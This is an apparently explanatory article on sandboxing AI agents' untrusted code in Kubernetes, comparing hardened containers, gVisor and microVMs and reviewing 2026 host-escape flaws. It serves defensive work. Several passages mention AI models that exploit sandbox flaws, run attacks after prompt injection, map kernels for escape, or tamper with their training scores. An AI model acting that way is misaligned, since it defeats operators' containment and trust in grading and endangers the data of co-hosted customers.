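Control of one node doesn't automatically give an attacker control of the whole cluster. The kubelet has its own credential, which identifies the node to the API server. In a cluster with the standard restrictions for nodes, an attacker with this credential can read only the secrets that pods on that node use, and can change only that node and its pods.

The attacker's access can grow over time, however. The scheduler doesn't detect the compromise and may keep assigning new pods to the node, each with its own files and credentials. Sandboxes are often short-lived, and a busy node receives new ones constantly, so an attacker who stays hidden for a week can collect far more than was there on the first day.

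An attacker can get much further if any pod on the node has broad permissions. Anyone with the token of a management program that can read all secrets or start privileged pods anywhere effectively controls the cluster. In the break-in at a cryptocurrency exchange that Unit 42 investigated, such a token was enough to reach the financial systems without any escape. Small clusters sometimes run the control plane on the same machines as other pods, so an escape to one of those machines may immediately give the attacker control of the cluster.

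An attacker who can run code in many sandboxes is more likely to reach a node with a valuable target. Suppose a cluster has 50 nodes, and one of them runs a management pod with a powerful token. A sandbox placed at random has a 2 percent chance of landing on that node. If an attacker gets scripts into 50 sandboxes, each placed independently at random, the chance that at least one lands there is about 64 percent. Actual schedulers don't place pods at random, but agent platforms do start many sandboxes for the same user. Operators should therefore keep pods with powerful tokens off nodes that run untrusted code.

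The attacker also gets any permissions the node has in the company's cloud account, because network rules that block sandboxes from the metadata address no longer help once the attacker controls the node.

After an escape, the operator can't trust anything on the node, so the safest course is to delete the machine and start a new one. The operator also has to replace every password, key and token that any pod on the node could use, and check whether the attacker has already used them elsewhere. Good records of which pods ran on which node make this work much quicker.

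### What hardening achieves

Hardening means removing powers and access that a container doesn't need. Kubernetes imposes some limits by default, and an operator can add several more without changing the underlying technology.

The simplest defence is to run the container's processes as an ordinary user. Only root can change many of the files in /proc, so Sarai lists this as a defence against the first two runc flaws. A script that analyses data can usually run this way easily. It is harder for coding agents, which often rely on being able to install system packages as root.

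User namespaces are a useful compromise for such agents. They let a process be root inside its container while the node treats it as an ordinary user. They also help against the first two runc flaws. LXC's developers, who work on another container system, consider containers without user namespaces so insecure that they don't count escapes from them as security flaws. But in Kubernetes an operator has to turn user namespaces on for each pod, and even the large Amazon system doesn't use them.

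Linux also divides root's powers into separate capabilities, such as the power to configure the network or mount disks. An operator can remove all of them from a container that only runs scripts. Another setting stops a process from gaining powers by starting a program that has more.

Linux's seccomp feature can block system calls that a program shouldn't need. Kubernetes doesn't apply the container runtime's standard seccomp filter to every pod unless the operator asks for it. If a kernel flaw is in a rarely used system call that the filter blocks, a script can't reach the faulty code. An operator can write a stricter filter for a pod that does only one kind of work, but a filter that blocks too much will break legitimate scripts. For example, blocking Unix sockets would break some of Python's tools for running several processes at once.

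AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux features, add another layer of protection by using security labels to limit which files a process can use, even if it runs as root. Sarai reports that, with standard settings, AppArmor helped against the first runc flaw but not the second, and that the reverse was true of SELinux. The third flaw could prevent runc from applying the labels at all, so neither feature was reliable once an attacker combined the flaws. To defend against the third flaw, Sarai recommended running runc itself without root's powers, which blocks most of the harmful writes.

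Kubernetes combines many of these measures in its Pod Security Standards, which form part of Kubernetes' *Security*. There are three levels:

- Privileged imposes no restrictions.
- Baseline forbids the most dangerous settings, including privileged mode and mounted node directories, and so also blocks the usual way of exposing the runtime's control socket.
- Restricted also requires an ordinary user and a system-call filter, removes nearly all capabilities and stops processes from gaining new powers.

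An operator can use a label to enforce a level for a Kubernetes namespace. The restricted level is a sensible minimum for pods that run a model's scripts, and the data-analysis assistant's scripts should run under it without changes. The restricted level doesn't require user namespaces, so the operator should consider adding them separately.

The restricted level rules out the dangerous configurations almost completely and makes flaws in runc harder to exploit. It protects much less against flaws in the kernel. The SCTPhantom test succeeded against a container with the standard filter and without the main administrative capabilities, and the flaw didn't require the attacker to start as root. The attack on Unix sockets used only system calls that the standard filters allow. Hardening can still stop some kernel attacks, and Field Effect recommends enforcing container security controls to reduce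 exposure to the 2022 flaw. But even a well-hardened container has to make some system calls, and an operator can't know in advance which of them contain a flaw.

DepthFirst concludes that organisations should stop treating containers as a security boundary and recommends moving untrusted workloads into microVMs. Some scepticism is reasonable, because DepthFirst sells security services and was publicising its own discovery. Containers do stop most harmful code, including nearly all that a model writes by mistake. But the argument is convincing for nodes that run strangers' code next to valuable data, where a single unpatched flaw can expose everything.

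### The NCSC's advice and models' ability to escape

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes levels of isolation in its guidance for organisations that use AI agents. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the lowest level is an agent that runs alongside other workloads without isolation, and the highest is dedicated hardware separated from other workloads. A container on the same node as the company's database is well short of the highest level. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency calls for robust sandboxing, tightly managed access and human oversight as well as isolation.

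The NCSC also warns that an agent could itself find and exploit weak settings or flaws in its sandbox. Frontier models' scores on a test of escaping deliberately weakened containers rose between late 2025 and spring 2026. Because researchers planted the flaws, the test doesn't show how likely an escape is in a cluster whose operator has removed the dangerous settings and installed the available patches.

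Red Hat points out that an attacker can use a prompt injection to make an agent run a published attack. The model then doesn't need to discover a flaw itself.

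## How do gVisor and small virtual machines protect the node, and at what cost?

Even a well-hardened container sends its system calls to the node's kernel. gVisor and virtual machines give each sandbox a separate kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through another barrier to reach the node. Both use extra time and memory, and how much depends on what the code does. A script that mostly does arithmetic runs at nearly full speed under either, while a large software build can take about twice as long.

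### Opening a file in three designs

Suppose the data-analysis assistant runs each customer's scripts in a separate pod, and a script opens a spreadsheet.

In an ordinary container, Python makes a system call to open the file. The processor switches to its privileged mode and runs the node's kernel. The kernel checks the call against the container's filter, if there is one, looks up the file's name in the container's tree of files, and checks the script's permissions. It then returns a file descriptor, a number the script uses to read the file. To break out to the node, an attacker needs one exploitable flaw in any part of the kernel that the permitted calls can reach.

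Under gVisor, a program called the Sentry does the kernel's work for the container, although it runs on the node as an ordinary process. A strict filter stops the script's system call before the node's kernel carries it out, and gVisor passes the call to the Sentry. The Sentry keeps its own records of the container's files, processes and connections. If the spreadsheet is stored on the node, the Sentry asks a helper process, the Gofer, to open it. The Gofer has slightly more access to the node than the Sentry does. It opens the file through the node's kernel and passes back a file descriptor, which the Sentry uses to read the file for the script. (With a setting called directfs, the Sentry can open files itself.)

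The Sentry handles many system calls without involving the node's kernel. If a script asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. For other calls, the Sentry makes system calls to the node's kernel, but gVisor never forwards the script's call unchanged. So its developers had to write their own version of every Linux feature it supports.

An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first. Its developers wrote it in Go, which prevents the memory errors behind many kernel flaws. From inside the Sentry, the attacker would see an empty file tree and could make only a limited set of system calls, which normally excludes starting programs or opening network connections. To get further, the attacker would need a second flaw, in a part of the node's kernel that those calls can reach. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely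 to be in both.

A virtual machine contains a complete operating system with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The script's system call goes to the guest kernel. If the spreadsheet is already in memory, the guest kernel can return the data without involving the node. Otherwise, it sends a request to a virtual disk. The processor then pauses the virtual machine and passes control to the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. On Linux this is usually KVM, part of the node's kernel. KVM passes the request to a virtual machine monitor, a program on the node that imitates the disk and fetches the data.

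The guest kernel is often Linux too, so taking it over may be no harder than attacking the node's kernel from an ordinary container. But the guest kernel serves only one sandbox. To reach the node, the attacker also needs a flaw in KVM, in one of the imitated devices or in the processor. The main reason to expect fewer such flaws is that a virtual machine has far fewer ways to interact with the node than a container does. However, Moore and Zenla (2025) point out in *Goldilocks Isolation* that KVM is part of Linux, so everyone who relies on KVM also relies on the whole Linux kernel. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product that uses a different hypervisor.

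### Kata Containers and Firecracker

Kata Containers and Firecracker do different jobs. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that Amazon engineers built for services that run customers' short programs. It emulates only a few devices, so its microVMs start quickly and attackers have less code to target.

Kata Containers is a container runtime that starts a virtual machine for each pod it runs and puts the pod's containers inside. It can create the machine with any of several monitors, including Firecracker and the much larger QEMU, which imitates many kinds of hardware. Kata's main advantage is that Kubernetes can manage the virtual machine much like any other pod. Companies that build their own sandbox platforms often use Firecracker without Kata, since they don't need Kubernetes to manage each machine.

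*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine. Another benefit, according to the paper, is that the node and the guest can exchange messages directly through a Firecracker virtual device. The operator can use it to provide only the channels a job needs, without connecting the guest to a general network.

### Choosing a boundary with RuntimeClass

Kubernetes lets each pod use a different runtime through a setting called RuntimeClass. Kubernetes developers introduced it mainly for sandboxes, and *KEP-585*, the original proposal, names both Kata and gVisor. An operator installs the runtime on the nodes, then creates a RuntimeClass that gives it a name, such as "gvisor". A pod runs on gVisor if its specification includes the line `runtimeClassName: gvisor`.

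In the data-analysis assistant's cluster, only the pods that run scripts need this line. The assistant, the database and the payment service can stay in ordinary containers and run as fast as before.

According to Kubernetes' *Runtime Class*, a pod fails if it names a runtime class that doesn't exist or that its node can't run, so a mistake in the name is fairly safe. Leaving the name out is more dangerous, because the pod then starts with the default runtime, usually as an ordinary container, and nothing reports an error. An operator should therefore set the cluster to reject any script pod that doesn't name a runtime class.

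A RuntimeClass can also restrict its pods to nodes that support the runtime, and specify how much extra memory and processor time the runtime uses. The scheduler adds this overhead to each pod's request. If a node has 30 GB of memory left after the database's request, and each sandbox requests 0.5 GB, 60 ordinary containers would fit. If the sandboxes were virtual machines and the operator specified an overhead of 0.15 GB for each, only 46 would fit. Without the specified overhead, the scheduler would still place 60, and the node could run short of memory.

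### Start-up time

Amazon's engineers published a paper on Firecracker in 2020, and Firecracker's low overhead helped make microVMs popular. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the usual figures of about 125 milliseconds to boot a microVM and 3 MB of memory for the monitor. These figures exclude the time to start a container inside the microVM and the memory that the guest uses.

Moore and Zenla timed the complete start of a container, with the image already downloaded, on a server with 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and averaged five runs. They also timed a search for prime numbers and a build of the Linux kernel, which reads and writes many files. Docker represents ordinary containers in the table.

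| | Docker | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.91 s | 2.42 s |
| Prime-number test, events per second | 367.8 | 366.9 | 366.7 | 183.8 |
| Time to build the Linux kernel, compared with Docker | 1 | 1.7 to 2.6 | 1.6 to 2.2 | did not run |

The build figures are ranges because Moore and Zenla report only the percentages by which their own product was "faster", which can mean either a higher speed or a shorter time. Their tests date from January 2025, so current versions may perform differently. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) also warns against treating such differences as fixed percentages, since they depend on the hardware, storage, network setup and machine load.

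In this test, gVisor added 0.11 seconds to start-up time, Kata 1.34 seconds and Firecracker 1.85 seconds. Virtual machines take longer partly because each needs its own virtual processors, disks and network interfaces. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that a new microVM can't simply share these with one that is already running, the way a new process can share memory with its parent.

The delay matters less the longer a sandbox runs. At DeepSeek, the median container sandbox lasts 17.4 minutes, according to Huang and colleagues, and 1.85 seconds is less than 0.2 percent of that. But starting a new Kata machine for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds takes many times longer than running the script.

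Other parts of start-up often take longer than setting up the isolation boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image included three large Python packages, on a machine that had no copy of the image. The sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the part of the image that held the packages. Adding Firecracker's 1.85 seconds would have made the wait about a tenth longer. The network restrictions that Yan and colleagues install in each of Amazon's training sandboxes raised the median creation time by 1.5 seconds, from 2.2 to 3.7, which is slightly more than Kata added in Moore and Zenla's test.

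Operators can hide much of this delay by starting sandboxes before anyone needs them, but the waiting sandboxes use memory.

### Memory

Memory use is often the bigger drawback of virtual machines. DeepSeek has run 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on one node. Its nodes average roughly 1.6 TB of memory, which leaves about 2 GB for each microVM or 0.5 GB for each container.

The difference isn't all overhead, since DeepSeek uses microVMs for different tasks, and Huang and colleagues present both numbers as levels they have reached rather than limits. One node they observed for a day peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, a ratio of two to one. But if a company needed four times as many nodes to run the same number of sandboxes, that would matter much more than a start-up delay of a second or two.

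Huang and colleagues identify two main sources of wasted memory. When a program in a microVM reads a file, the guest kernel and the node's kernel may each keep a copy in memory. The guest kernel also doesn't automatically return memory to the node when a program frees it. Most sandboxes have more memory than they need, so the guest kernel has little need to clear old files from memory.

DeepSeek reduces the first kind of waste by letting microVMs read shared disk images directly from the node's memory. However, the guest then needs memory equal to 1/64 of the disk's size to keep track of the disk, so a 128 GB disk takes up 2 GB of the guest's memory before the script has read anything. DeepSeek therefore does this only for its read-only base images and tools. For larger writable disks, it uses software that clears file data the guest hasn't touched for a while and returns the memory to the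 node. In a test, this cut memory use by 21.2 percent.

Restoring a microVM from a saved snapshot can also save memory, because it loads only the parts of the snapshot that the program uses. *Nanvix* (2026) compares Linux microVMs with a very small virtual machine built to run single functions. The same application used about ten times as much memory in a freshly started Linux microVM as in the small machine, but only about 1.4 to 2 times as much in one restored from a snapshot.

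gVisor wastes less memory than a virtual machine because it has no guest Linux to start and can request and release memory while a program runs. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry also leaves many jobs to the node's kernel that a guest kernel would do itself, such as keeping copies of files. This saves memory but makes some programs slower.

### Calculation, files and networking

gVisor and Kata barely slow ordinary calculation, because arithmetic runs directly on the processor and needs no system calls. Under both, the prime-number test ran within 0.4 percent of Docker's speed. Firecracker ran at half speed, but Moore and Zenla attribute this to the software they used to connect it to containers, which probably made poor use of the four virtual processors. Their result is a reason to test a particular setup before adopting it, but it isn't evidence that microVMs halve the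 speed of calculation.

gVisor loses most of its time on system calls, because it has to intercept each one. Older versions did this with ptrace, a Linux feature intended for debugging. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced the current method, which exchanges data through shared memory and works well on nodes that are themselves virtual machines. gVisor can also use the processor's virtualisation features to intercept system calls. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, this is generally the fastest option on a physical machine.

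A virtual machine doesn't have this problem, since the guest kernel handles system calls itself. In Moore and Zenla's tests, Kata and Firecracker even started new processes faster than Docker. Yet Kata was almost as slow as gVisor at building the Linux kernel, probably because a build also reads and writes thousands of files, and under Kata these operations may have to leave the virtual machine.

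*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, for healthcare AI agents running on Kubernetes, reading a file from beginning to end took roughly 20 to 40 percent longer under gVisor. This hardly affected how quickly the agents responded, because they spent most of their time waiting for the language model. The data-analysis assistant reads one spreadsheet per question, so its users would probably not notice the difference. A coding agent that builds a large project and runs its tests many times would slow down more.

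gVisor also has its own network software. In the same deployment, it added about 2 to 5 milliseconds each time an agent opened a connection. A reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the extra delay was at most 1 percent of the wait. A busy web server is a much harder test. With the web server nginx, Moore and Zenla measured 15 milliseconds for Docker and 220 for gVisor. Their own product took 18 milliseconds, and Kata performed similarly.

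Kata did less well in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), which tested web servers on Arm processors and found that Kata had the lowest throughput of the systems compared at almost every file size. Scripts written by a model rarely serve thousands of web requests, so these results matter more to an operator who wants stronger isolation for every pod in the cluster.

### Programs and hardware that cause trouble

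gVisor's developers have to write their own version of each Linux feature, so some programs don't work under it. The Agent Sandbox project describes gVisor as compatible with most Linux system calls, but the exceptions can be important. Yan and colleagues block sandboxes' outgoing traffic with a packet filter that gVisor only partly supports, so switching to gVisor could weaken their network protection unless they blocked the traffic another way. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that build tools can depend on subtle details of system calls, which makes them more likely to have problems under gVisor.

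A virtual machine runs a real Linux kernel, so most Linux programs behave normally in it. It is also safer for a coding agent that needs to build container images, because the agent can have root access and run Docker inside the virtual machine without needing a privileged container on the node.

Developers often use port forwarding to connect directly from their own computers to a program in a pod. According to Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, port forwarding isn't compatible with gVisor or Kata, so developers have to connect through a separate router.

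Graphics processors (GPUs) complicate the choice further. Firecracker has traditionally supported only a few devices, and GPUs were not among them. Kata can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine if its monitor supports this, but several small sandboxes then can't easily share it. gVisor can pass commands to Nvidia's driver on the node, which lets many GPU programs run but also exposes part of that driver to untrusted code. DeepSeek runs GPU code in containers that it prepares in advance, which can share a GPU or reserve one. It uses full virtual machines with a virtual graphics device for work such as browsers and video games.

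The most common practical obstacle to using virtual machines is that most cloud nodes are already virtual machines. Running one inside another requires nested virtualisation, which not every cloud machine offers. Yan and colleagues cite the need for physical machines or nested virtualisation as a reason for not using microVMs. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor* guide lists nested virtualisation as a requirement for running Kata on a test cluster, and also describes a Kata service on Microsoft's cloud that uses Microsoft's own hypervisor. gVisor doesn't need nested virtualisation.

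Renting physical machines avoids the problem, but they come only in large sizes. Moore and Zenla give a starting price of more than $4 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with less than $0.01 for the smallest virtual machine. This comparison overstates the cost of physical machines, since one can run many sandboxes. At $4 an hour, a machine costs 4 cents an hour per sandbox if a company runs 100 at a time, or 80 cents if it runs five.

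### Does untrusted code need a virtual machine?

gVisor's developers don't accept that a virtual machine is automatically safer. They argue that security depends on what the node exposes to the sandbox. The code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call, and a monitor may have broad access to the node if nobody has confined it. That last point applies less to Firecracker, which comes with a tool that restricts the monitor's own access. But the general argument is reasonable, because a virtual machine with many imitated devices gives an attacker many places to look for a flaw.

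Relying on gVisor means assuming that the Sentry is hard to take over and that the few system calls it can make rarely lead to a flaw in the node's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because the node's operating system still handles some system calls. gVisor's developers would answer that the Sentry makes those calls itself and chooses their contents. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither establishes how much an attacker could do with the remaining calls.

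Red Hat recommends Kata for any workload unless the operator is confident that it won't run arbitrary or AI-generated code. It considers an ordinary container sufficient if the workload can only read data and has tightly limited access. In a demonstration Red Hat describes, a prompt injection leads a model to write harmful code. The code breaks out of an ordinary container and reaches the cluster's secrets, but a Kata virtual machine contains it.

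Red Hat sells a version of Kata, and its demonstration compares Kata only with an ordinary container. The demonstration is good evidence for adding a second kernel, but it doesn't show that this kernel has to run in a virtual machine. The same is true of *Tide* (2026), which argues that a machine serving many customers needs a stronger boundary than a shared kernel. *Tide* calls microVMs the usual choice on platforms that host agents, with Amazon's AgentCore and the sandbox company E2B as examples. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker's hosted sandboxes also use microVMs. These companies have strong reasons to choose carefully, but they also have the staff and hardware to run thousands of microVMs, and many Kubernetes operators don't.

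*Tracekit Box* compares the two designs and uses Firecracker because a processor-enforced boundary with few devices seemed the strongest option that could still start a new machine for every job. This assumes that the interface between a microVM and the node has fewer exploitable flaws than the Sentry and its system calls, which is plausible for Firecracker but less certain for Kata with QEMU.

An operator can also combine boundaries. DeepSeek runs ordinary containers inside larger virtual machines, so code that exploits a kernel flaw from one container reaches the virtual machine's kernel and the other containers there, but not the physical machine. This uses much less memory than giving every sandbox its own virtual machine. In *Sandboxing and AI*, a survey of the options, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers several layers, with gVisor inside Kubernetes and monitoring throughout.

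For most operators who run strangers' code on Kubernetes, moving from ordinary containers to either gVisor or small virtual machines probably matters more than which of the two they choose. gVisor is easier to adopt on cloud nodes and starts faster. Virtual machines run more Linux software and are the more cautious choice against determined attackers, if the nodes have enough memory.

### When one owner runs all the code

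Some researchers use ordinary containers or even lighter methods for training and testing models. They usually own all the code on the machines and can replace anything that breaks, so speed and storage may matter more to them than protection against a kernel attack.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents without containers. Each agent gets a private directory and its own mount namespace, and the Linux command chroot makes that directory look like the whole file system. The system stores a compressed Python environment, typically about 100 MB, in place of the usual container image for each task or group of tasks.

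SWE-MiniSandbox reduced storage from 295 GB to 13.5 GB (about 95 percent) for one set of 50,000 tasks, and from 605 GB to 89 GB (85 percent) for another set of 500. Preparing an environment took about 24 seconds instead of 89 when 128 ran in parallel. Models trained in SWE-MiniSandbox scored about as well as those trained in containers. One model solved 9.2 percent of the test tasks after training in SWE-MiniSandbox and 8.6 percent after training in containers, while another solved 11.8 and 12.4 percent, respectively.

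The advantage disappeared when the researchers ran 256 environments on one machine. Preparation took almost as long as with containers, and a complete attempt at a task took 551 seconds, compared with 431 for containers. When the researchers split the 256 environments across two machines, the environments again ran faster than containers.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary is lighter than a container's, which makes it "less suitable for running untrusted or potentially malicious code". Much of their storage saving, however, comes from replacing large images with small Python environments that share common files. An operator could probably save a lot of storage in the same way without giving up containers. DeepSeek, for example, builds both its container and microVM sandboxes from shared, read-only layers.

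*Sandlock* similarly argues that containers and microVMs involve too much machinery for a single command, such as a Python script that takes 50 milliseconds. It describes a tool that aims to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. Such a tool can limit what a script reads and which websites it contacts. But the script still uses the node's kernel, so a kernel flaw that the tool's restrictions don't cover could let the script escape.

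*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can deploy software, with 136 tasks that involve building container images and configuring Docker or Kubernetes. This work needs broad powers because the agents must have a working copy of Docker, so each run gets a Docker service in a privileged container. A proxy records the agents' network requests and allows access only to package and image registries. The benchmark contains no real passwords or keys.

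Ding and colleagues state that this setup is meant to prevent accidental and opportunistic access, "not a hostile-model kernel escape", and they tell users not to run it against shared or production clusters. Their own audit found that an early version had given agents access to the Docker socket of the program that graded them, which shows how easily even careful researchers can give an agent more access than they intended. Nothing suggests that an agent took advantage of the mistake. They fixed it and now test the isolation with every release.

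Using any of these lighter setups means assuming that the code is unlikely to attack the kernel, or that a successful attack would reach little of value. Owning the code doesn't guarantee either. A company's own agent can read a malicious web page, and a model in training may write code to tamper with its score. Yan and colleagues treat their models' code as untrusted even though Amazon owns everything involved. The assumption is safest when the nodes hold no secrets and no other team's work, and when the operator can delete and recreate them.

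Dedicated nodes are therefore often a better choice than a stronger boundary around each sandbox. If the nodes are cloud virtual machines, the provider's hypervisor already separates them from other machines. An attacker who escapes onto a node that runs only training tasks finds no customer database there. DeepSeek still uses microVMs for security tasks, where a model may be practising attacks, and ordinary containers for most software engineering tasks.

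The table shows how these considerations apply to three common workloads. All three also need limits on resources, credentials and network access, which neither gVisor nor a virtual machine provides.

| Workload | Boundary | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One team's internal scripts | A hardened container, or gVisor if the agent reads text from outside the company | Most failures will be honest mistakes, which a container handles well. Planted text could lead to a real attack, and gVisor adds only about a tenth of a second at the start. |
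| Training runs on a dedicated cluster | Hardened containers on nodes with nothing else of value, and microVMs for tasks that involve hacking | Thousands of sandboxes run at once, so memory is the main cost. An escape would mostly reach other training tasks, which the operator can repeat. |
| A service for many customers | A separate virtual machine for each customer's session, or gVisor where the nodes can't run virtual machines, with databases on other nodes | Some customers or their files may be hostile, and one escape from an ordinary container could expose everyone's data. |

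## How do the stronger boundaries fail?

gVisor and virtual machines keep a script's system calls away from the node's kernel, but they can't separate a sandbox from its node completely. In 2026, researchers published at least five ways for code in a Linux virtual machine to attack its host, the machine it runs on. One of them worked against a commercial sandbox service for AI agents. Operators therefore need to limit what an attacker can reach after breaking through.

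### What a virtual machine still shares with its host

Suppose the data-analysis assistant's scripts run in microVMs on a physical node, their host. When a script sends a packet, the guest kernel passes it to a virtual network card, and the host's kernel forwards it with the same networking code it uses for every other virtual machine. When a script saves a file, the host's storage code may write the data to a disk that other sandboxes also use. KVM, also part of the host's kernel, controls which memory each virtual machine can use. The scripts also share processor caches with other sandboxes.

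A flaw in any of these shared parts can expose data even if the guest kernel has no flaws. For example, The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) reports that a flaw in shared storage let customers of Cloudflare's container service read data that other customers' deleted containers had left on the same servers.

### Vercel's challenge

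Vercel's sandbox service runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, on physical machines that Vercel rents from Amazon. Vercel treats only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes that the code inside is hostile and fully controls the guest kernel. The firewall runs on the host, where code in the sandbox can't switch it off.

Vercel (2026) invited outside researchers to break this design between August 18 and September 1, with a prize pool of $1 million. They could try to escape to the host, read or crash another customer's sandbox, or get past the firewall. Escaping from the container into the microVM didn't count. Rewards ranged from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $50,000 for one that could let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Participants had to demonstrate each flaw with a working attack, so findings based only on reading code didn't qualify.

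Vercel's chief technology officer had already tested the sandbox with an open-weight model that had no safeguards. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas, and wrote a fuzzer, a program that looks for flaws by feeding other software malformed input.

### PwnEscape

The most serious finding, which affected far more than Vercel, came from Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai. Specially made network packets from a virtual machine could make the host leak its memory, crash, or run an attacker's code. The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, became public in October under the nickname PwnEscape.

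Only the memory leak was demonstrated on Vercel's live service. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), each packet could carry back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, for as long as the sandbox kept sending them. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long. At 1,000 packets a second, the leak would total about 115 MB an hour, although much of that would probably be useless to an attacker.

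Yibelo tested the other two attacks only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. One crashed a host and every sandbox on it with just two packets, and the other gave him administrator control of a host.

AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), an advisory from a Linux distribution, explains that PwnEscape is a flaw in the host kernel's networking code, not in KVM as some reports say. The faulty code, which dates from 2008 and 2010, used information from the guest without checking it properly. A microVM doesn't protect against such a flaw because its packets have to pass through the host's networking code.

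The Linux kernel's vulnerability team rated PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine on the host. This limits the danger for many companies, but not for a sandbox service, where every customer runs code that way. In *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM*, Cimpanu (2026) considers the flaw more dangerous than the year's earlier KVM escapes because it doesn't depend on an unusual virtual machine setup.

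The fix adds a missing check at five places in the networking code. It deliberately leaves out a fuller check at the point where packets enter the kernel, and its developer, Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat, calls it "a defence in depth measure". As of mid-October, nobody had reported a real attack. On November 8, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported that pwn.ai had published a technique for using PwnEscape to break out of Firecracker and run code as root on the host, which made installing the fix more urgent.

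Yibelo used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning model in his search. His team directed the work and tested the model's promising ideas on their own machines. The flawed code had been in Linux for about 18 years when Yibelo began looking in August.

### What the challenge did not break

PwnEscape earned the maximum reward of $50,000 and was the only report that Vercel rated critical, according to Cimpanu. The Hacker News writes that Vercel reported in its findings that no participant showed they had read a customer's files, secrets or application data. Pwn.ai found no mistakes in how Vercel had configured the sandbox and considered it better hardened than the industry norm.

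These results are encouraging for Firecracker, since PwnEscape bypassed it rather than breaking it. But a two-week contest can't rule out other flaws. The network side of the boundary was also flawed. In October, AIR published a way to get past Vercel's network filter.

### Flaws in KVM

In June 2026, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published ITScape, a flaw in KVM itself that let code in a virtual machine run commands with the host kernel's privileges. Antipov reports that it also received a severity rating of 9.3, but it worked under narrower conditions than PwnEscape. It affected only hosts with 64-bit Arm processors whose kernels included code added between April 25, 2024 and the fix on June 5, 2026. Kim published a demonstration that safely reproduces the flaw rather than a ready-made attack, but warned that a skilled attacker could adapt the demonstration to a particular cloud.

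ITScape requires control of the guest kernel. Cloud customers normally have that control in the virtual machines they rent, but a script running as an ordinary user in a Kata container doesn't. The script would first have to exploit a flaw in the guest kernel, which is a good reason to harden the container even when it runs inside a virtual machine.

Such guest flaws are not rare. AlmaLinux's *CVE-2026-98276* (2026) describes one from November that any local account able to run code could exploit without special privileges. Kata's guest kernel is separate from the node's, so an operator who updates only the nodes may leave an old kernel running inside every sandbox.

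A different KVM flaw became public in November. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers at Terra Security used it to read about 127 GB of a host's memory from a virtual machine rented from the cloud provider DigitalOcean. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines. The researchers only read memory there, but on their own server they also changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory, which suggests that an attacker could tamper with a host as well as read its memory.

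This flaw affects only AMD hosts with nested virtualisation switched on, and the attacker needs root in a virtual machine on the host. Many cloud providers were safe because they had not enabled the feature on AMD hosts. But operators who want to run Kata on ordinary cloud nodes often need nested virtualisation, so they may choose a provider that offers it. Operators with physical nodes can usually switch it off, since their sandboxes don't need to run virtual machines of their own.

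The Linux kernel's vulnerability team rated the flaw's severity at 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary rating of 5.6 because it believed an attacker could only crash the host. The tests at DigitalOcean and on Terra's own server support the higher rating. A 2022 security fix had introduced the flaw by correcting one problem but leaving a related one.

### The processor

Virtual machines on the same host also share its processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its caches. Other code can sometimes infer secret data from these traces by timing its own memory accesses, which is called a side-channel attack.

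In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a side-channel attack that lets a virtual machine read its monitor's memory. It affected AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5 and one older generation of Intel processors. On a Zen 4 machine that used KVM and QEMU, the attack read about 32 bytes a second. At that rate, reading a megabyte would take almost nine hours, but reading a 256-bit key would take only a second once the attacker had located it.

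Linux developers fixed VMScape by clearing the processor's record of earlier guesses before the monitor runs again, usually with little loss of speed. Operators can reduce the wider risk by not running different customers' sandboxes on the same processor core at the same time. Many processors run two threads on each core, and Firecracker's developers recommend turning this off on machines that several customers share, though this reduces how much work the machine can do. gVisor relies on the node's kernel and processor for protection against side channels.

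### gVisor's own flaws

gVisor has had security flaws too, but the best-known ones are milder than PwnEscape or ITScape. CVE-2018-16359 was a gap in the filter around the Sentry that could let an attacker rename files on the node. CVE-2023-7258 let a program with root access and permission to mount volumes crash its own sandbox. CVE-2025-2713 let ordinary users inside a sandbox open files they should not have had access to. None of the three alone gave an attacker control of the node.

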